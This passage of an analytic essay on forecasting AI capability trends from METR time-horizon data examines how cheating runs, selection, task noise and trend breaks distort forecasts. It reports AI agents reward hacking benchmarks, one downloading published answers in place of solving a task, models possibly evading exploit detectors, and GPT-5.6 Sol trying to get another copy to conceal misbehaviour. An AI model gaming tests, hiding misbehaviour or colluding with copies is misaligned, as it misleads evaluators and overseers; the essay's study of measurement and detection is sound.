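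| Treatment of cheating runs | Horizon in June 2026 | Date if it doubles every four months | Date at that rule's own growth since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | August 2028 | May 2028 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | October 2027 | No earlier figure |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | February 2027 or earlier | August 2026 or earlier |

The last column is more consistent because it scores the old and new models by the same rule, but it is also less certain because each growth rate comes from two models. The generous rule gives a date that has already passed, but METR's tasks can't be used to check that forecast because METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A forecaster should never add a generously scored new model to a strictly scored history, because the resulting jump in the trend would come entirely from the scoring.

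A range from 2026 to 2028 is too wide to be much use, which is the usual complaint about worst-case bounds. The statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and gave them up as too conservative. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but make the conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

One fairly mild assumption is that a model that cheated on some runs would otherwise have done no better on them than on comparable runs where it didn't cheat. The top of the range then drops to the figure calculated without the cheating runs, and the first column of dates narrows to between October 2027 and August 2028. Both ranges are worth printing, because a reader who rejects the assumption can use the wider one.

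Setting uncertain results to their lowest and highest possible values gives valid bounds on an average, but may not bound a time horizon, because a horizon comes from a fitted curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), counting every Claude Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. So if a model cheated on short tasks, counting those runs as failures could raise its horizon. The forecaster has to try counting some runs as successes and others as failures, as well as the two extremes, and report the widest range.

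These bounds also apply only to the horizon on METR's tasks, and don't limit how far that horizon overstates what the model can do at work.

### Equal preparation

If newer models have had more training for a test than older ones, the forecaster can give every model the same task-specific training before fitting the trend, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

They tested this adjustment on comparisons between models and not on forecasts, but the result comes close to a backtest. Because equal practice removed the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K, a line through the older models' adjusted scores would have predicted the newer models' adjusted scores about right on average. (It's not a strict test, because they fitted both groups together.)

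Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that models generally need a good deal of task-specific training before the comparison is fair. A forecaster can check whether they have had enough by adding training in stages and measuring the newer models' lead after each one. If the lead is still shrinking at the last stage, the adjustment is incomplete.

The paper names two other drawbacks. The evaluator has to pay for the extra training, though it costs little compared with the original training run, and suitable data may be expensive or not exist. If a company trained on its own private collection of similar tasks, outsiders may be unable to match it. Outsiders also can't train closed models further without the company's help. I expect long agent tasks, which forecasters now care about most, to be the hardest case.

 

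The adjustment can also remove real improvement, if people will use a model for the very thing it practised.

Correcting for selection takes less work. If one company publishes the best of 27 variants and another the best of 3, a forecaster who knows those numbers can subtract the expected inflation from each score before fitting a line. Companies rarely disclose how many variants they tested.

### A curve that can turn down

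All the trends so far rise or level off. Experimenters who measured the target under increasing pressure have often found that it peaks and then falls, so the fitted formula should allow for a decline. Zhang and colleagues constrain their fitted capability boundary to rise with computing power or stay flat, so it cannot show one.

Gao and colleagues still provide the best test of a curve that rises and then falls. They chose their best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held up to 60,000. But they could measure the gold reward directly, and the estimate of where the peak falls depends heavily on how far those measurements extend.

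Take the invented curve from earlier, d(1 − 0.2d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. A forecaster measures the target at d = 1, 1.5 and 2, which means picking from about 6, 25 and 150 answers. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.05 and happens to land exactly on the curve. The fit recovers the right formula, but the 95% range for the 0.2 runs from about 0.1 to 0.3. The peak could then come anywhere between 120 answers and 100 million. One more measurement at d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, narrows this to between roughly 550 and 6,100. (The true peak is at about 1,400.)

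The method works well once somebody has measured the target past its peak, but poorly before that. It also depends on having the right formula, because a logarithmic curve can fit the same early data and stay high for much longer. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a scale of optimisation pressure on which to place successive generations of models. Forecasters can avoid needing one by plotting the target against the score, if they have data on both.

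### Coverage on later models

A forecaster can also watch for when an old curve stops fitting new models. Zhang and colleagues do this by measuring the share of new models that fall below a line that 98% of the old ones fell below. The coverage error is that share minus 98%. If it is negative, more than 2% of the new models have beaten the line.

This is the only one of the six procedures that has been tested directly on later models. The boundary held on four of six benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues tested only new models whose training compute fell within the range of the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the curve holds for larger training runs.

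They also calculate the error separately for different amounts of computing power. This is useful because an overall average could hide a shift like the one on MATH level 5, where the boundary moved up mainly among models trained with the most computing power.

The method needs many models. If the true share of models above a 98% line doubles from 2% to 4%, a forecaster needs about 400 new models to have a good chance of noticing. Zhang and colleagues had thousands, but a forecaster who follows leading models may get 20 in a year. In that case, using the median makes more sense. If the median line is accurate, 15 or more of 20 new models will land above it only about 2% of the time.

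Zhang and colleagues developed a method for selecting the models whose evaluations are most informative about the boundary, while spreading them across the range of computing power. With about 20% of the full evaluation budget, they recovered nearly the same boundary as with all of it. On GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough.

Coverage error shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause. New models might score above the trend line because of a better training method, more practice or leaked questions. A forecaster who also has a separate measure of the target can learn more by checking coverage on both. If new models exceed the old trend line for the score but not the one for the target, the gap between score and target has probably widened.

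### A chance that the trend breaks

Sometimes a trend that will continue and one that won't fit the past data equally well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, fitted four curves to METR's time-horizon results: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fit past results almost equally well, with a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) of about 0.067. But their forecasts differed widely. The horizon almost never reached a month under the levelling-off curve, but eventually did under each of the others.

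METR argues for an exponential trend, reporting that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. This is compatible with the reanalysis, which includes exponential growth among its four shapes and mostly uses newer data. Adding the older models to the reanalysis produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fitted well.

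Counting that kink as one break in about seven years gives a starting estimate of 1 − e^(−2/7), or 25%, for the probability of a break in any two-year period. One event is very thin evidence, so 30% is just as defensible.

Here is how much difference that makes. Start from METR's standard horizon of 11.3 hours and assume three doublings a year for two years, with an error of one doubling (one standard deviation) in the total. Then add a 30% chance of a break, equally likely at any moment in the two years:

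| Assumption | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 720 hours | 230 to 2,300 hours |
| Growth after a break is anywhere from 0 to 6 doublings a year | 720 hours | 140 to 3,600 hours |
| Growth after a break is anywhere from 0 to 3 doublings a year | 600 hours | 80 to 2,100 hours |

Allowing for a break in either direction widens the range from tenfold to about twenty-five-fold but doesn't change the median. The last row suits a forecaster who thinks optimisation pressure can only pull the target below its old trend. That assumption lowers the median by less than a fifth but the bottom of the range by almost two-thirds.

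The weakness of this method is that the forecaster chooses both the probability of a break and the range of growth rates, so someone who wants a particular answer can get it. Still, leaving out the break amounts to setting its probability at zero, which is also a choice and is harder to defend.

### Counting a discount once

Forecasters who combine these procedures can easily correct for the same problem twice. METR's standard horizon already counts cheating as failure, so a forecaster who starts from 11.3 hours and subtracts a percentage for reward hacking has discounted it twice. Maintainers' acceptance rates already reflect the gap between passing tests and being accepted, so a forecaster who extends those rates shouldn't deduct that gap again. If a forecast already requires a longer horizon on METR's tasks than at work, as Lifland's did, a separate penalty for unrealistic tasks repeats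 that correction.

METR's task lengths are noisy. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest are estimates. The tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they appear, because picking the highest of many noisy values tends to pick overestimates. METR estimated that correcting for this would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though it considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

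METR also tried fitting a curve of the same steepness to every model, which predicted held-out tasks better than its standard method. That change alone cuts the horizon by about 30%. Multiplying the two reductions gives a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes, but METR got 7 hours 51 minutes when it made both changes in the same analysis. The corrections mostly overlapped, so multiplying them would have pushed a forecast back by about two extra months at a four-month doubling time.

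The safest approach is to write down which error each correction removes, then apply all the corrections to the raw results and fit the curve once. Percentages taken from separate studies don't combine reliably.

### Exploits that nobody has found

The main objection to bounds is that they cover only detected cheating. If a model cheats without leaving an obvious trace, the run counts as an honest success under all of METR's rules, so even the lowest estimate may be too high.

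Better detection partly solves the problem, especially if someone measures how much the detector misses. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) took 456 agent runs from more than 31,000 public ones and had people label the exploits in them. Their scanner, which inspects a task before any agent attempts it, found between 77% and 100% of the known chains of flaws, depending on the benchmark, while an earlier scanner found between 23% and 94%. To judge whether an agent had used a flaw, they recorded events on the host computer as well as the agent's transcript. This method was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript.

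A forecaster can use figures like these to widen a bound. If a detector catches 80% of cheating runs and flags 12% of all runs, with no false alarms, the true share is about 15%. With two independent detectors, a forecaster can make a similar estimate without labelled data, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one detector finds 40 exploits, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, of which 10 are on neither list. Both detectors probably tend to miss the same subtle cases, which would make the estimate too low.

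These methods cannot account for exploits nobody has imagined, because people can test a detector only against exploits they know about. A falling rate of detected cheating might also mean that models have learned to evade detection. For that reason, METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less. OpenAI had told METR of cases where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

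The best way to account for undiscovered exploits is to check the result rather than the method. A maintainer can reject a patch that doesn't work without knowing how it passed the tests. A second measure based on such checks therefore also reflects the effects of these exploits, as long as they make the finished work worse.

Some exploits can't be detected from the finished work alone. In one task that Zheng and colleagues describe, agents had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset referred to the same entity. One agent built a program to do it, while another downloaded the answers from a public repository and converted them to the right format. Both runs got full marks, and a person who looked only at the finished files couldn't have told them apart. Isolating the scorer from the agent wouldn't help here, but setting a task whose answer doesn't exist anywhere yet would. A forecaster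 who wants protection from unknown exploits therefore needs both human checks and new tasks.

### Writing questions that are harder to game

The same reasoning applies to forecasting questions, because many people answer them and there must be a definite rule for who was right. A question such as "What will be the longest time horizon METR publishes by the end of 2027?" leaves several details unspecified, though it looks precise.

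METR doesn't test every model. When it last updated its list, in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon. METR publishes a figure once it has one it can defend, so a model that cheats a lot may be more likely to have none. Published figures can also change, and one correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A well-written forecasting question specifies the version of the tasks, how to treat runs that involve cheating, the date on which the published figure counts, and what happens if the figure is missing or METR marks it as unreliable.

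Private tasks protect against leaked answers. For most models, dropping the public tasks from METR's set changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public research tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Either way, a forecast question that specified private tasks would have resolved to a much lower figure.

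Keeping tasks private isn't enough if their topics are known. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 were, and that the topic of each was public. A company could train on similar material, perhaps without meaning to affect the chart. Refreshing the tasks makes this harder, but the new ones may differ in difficulty. Running a few older models on each new set shows how much of a change in scores comes from the tasks.

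METR's maintainer study is a good model for human checks. METR hid who wrote each patch, included some human-written ones, and paid reviewers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as AI systems write and review more of the code, which is a problem for any question that runs for years. Including some old patches in every round would reveal any shift.

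A forecasting question might read: "Of 300 patches written by the leading public model for problems reported after its release, what share will maintainers accept without knowing the author?" It should also specify the projects, the number of reviewers and the rule for resolving disagreements. At an acceptance rate near 50%, the result would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so a question about whether the rate exceeds a threshold should not set that threshold very close to the expected value.

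Asking the same forecasters to predict the automated score on those patches is useful because the difference between their two answers is their forecast of the gap, which a single answer would not show.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can add to the pressure. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt modelled this mathematically in the 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. In a standard example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

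Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution of the data depend on the prediction, where ordinary statistics treats it as fixed. They call a prediction rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data that appear once people have acted on it. They prove that repeatedly refitting the rule to new data converges to a stable rule if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex.

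Suppose developers would score 40 on some benchmark without any prompting, and each point in a prominent forecast spurs them to add half a point:

score = 40 + 0.5 × forecast

Suppose publishing a forecast of 60 leads to a score of 70, and each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the score. If the forecaster notices the error and publishes 70 next time, the score will be 75. With repeated corrections, the forecast and the score both approach 80. If each extra forecast point added more than one point to the score, these corrections would never settle on a value.

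With the score at 80, the forecaster has a perfect record, but half of the score exists because of the forecast. Whether that matters depends on how developers gained the extra 40 points. If all 40 reflect better models, the forecast worked as the chip industry's roadmaps did, by helping to bring about real progress. If only a quarter of them do, the capability that the score is meant to measure is at 50, and checking forecasts against scores would not reveal the 30-point gap.

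A forecast can also cause its own failure. If a company delays its next model after reading a forecast that the model will probably be dangerous, the prediction fails even though it was reasonable when it was made. Resolving questions through private tasks or human review doesn't prevent these reactions, but it leaves a developer who wants to beat the forecast with fewer ways to do so without improving the model.
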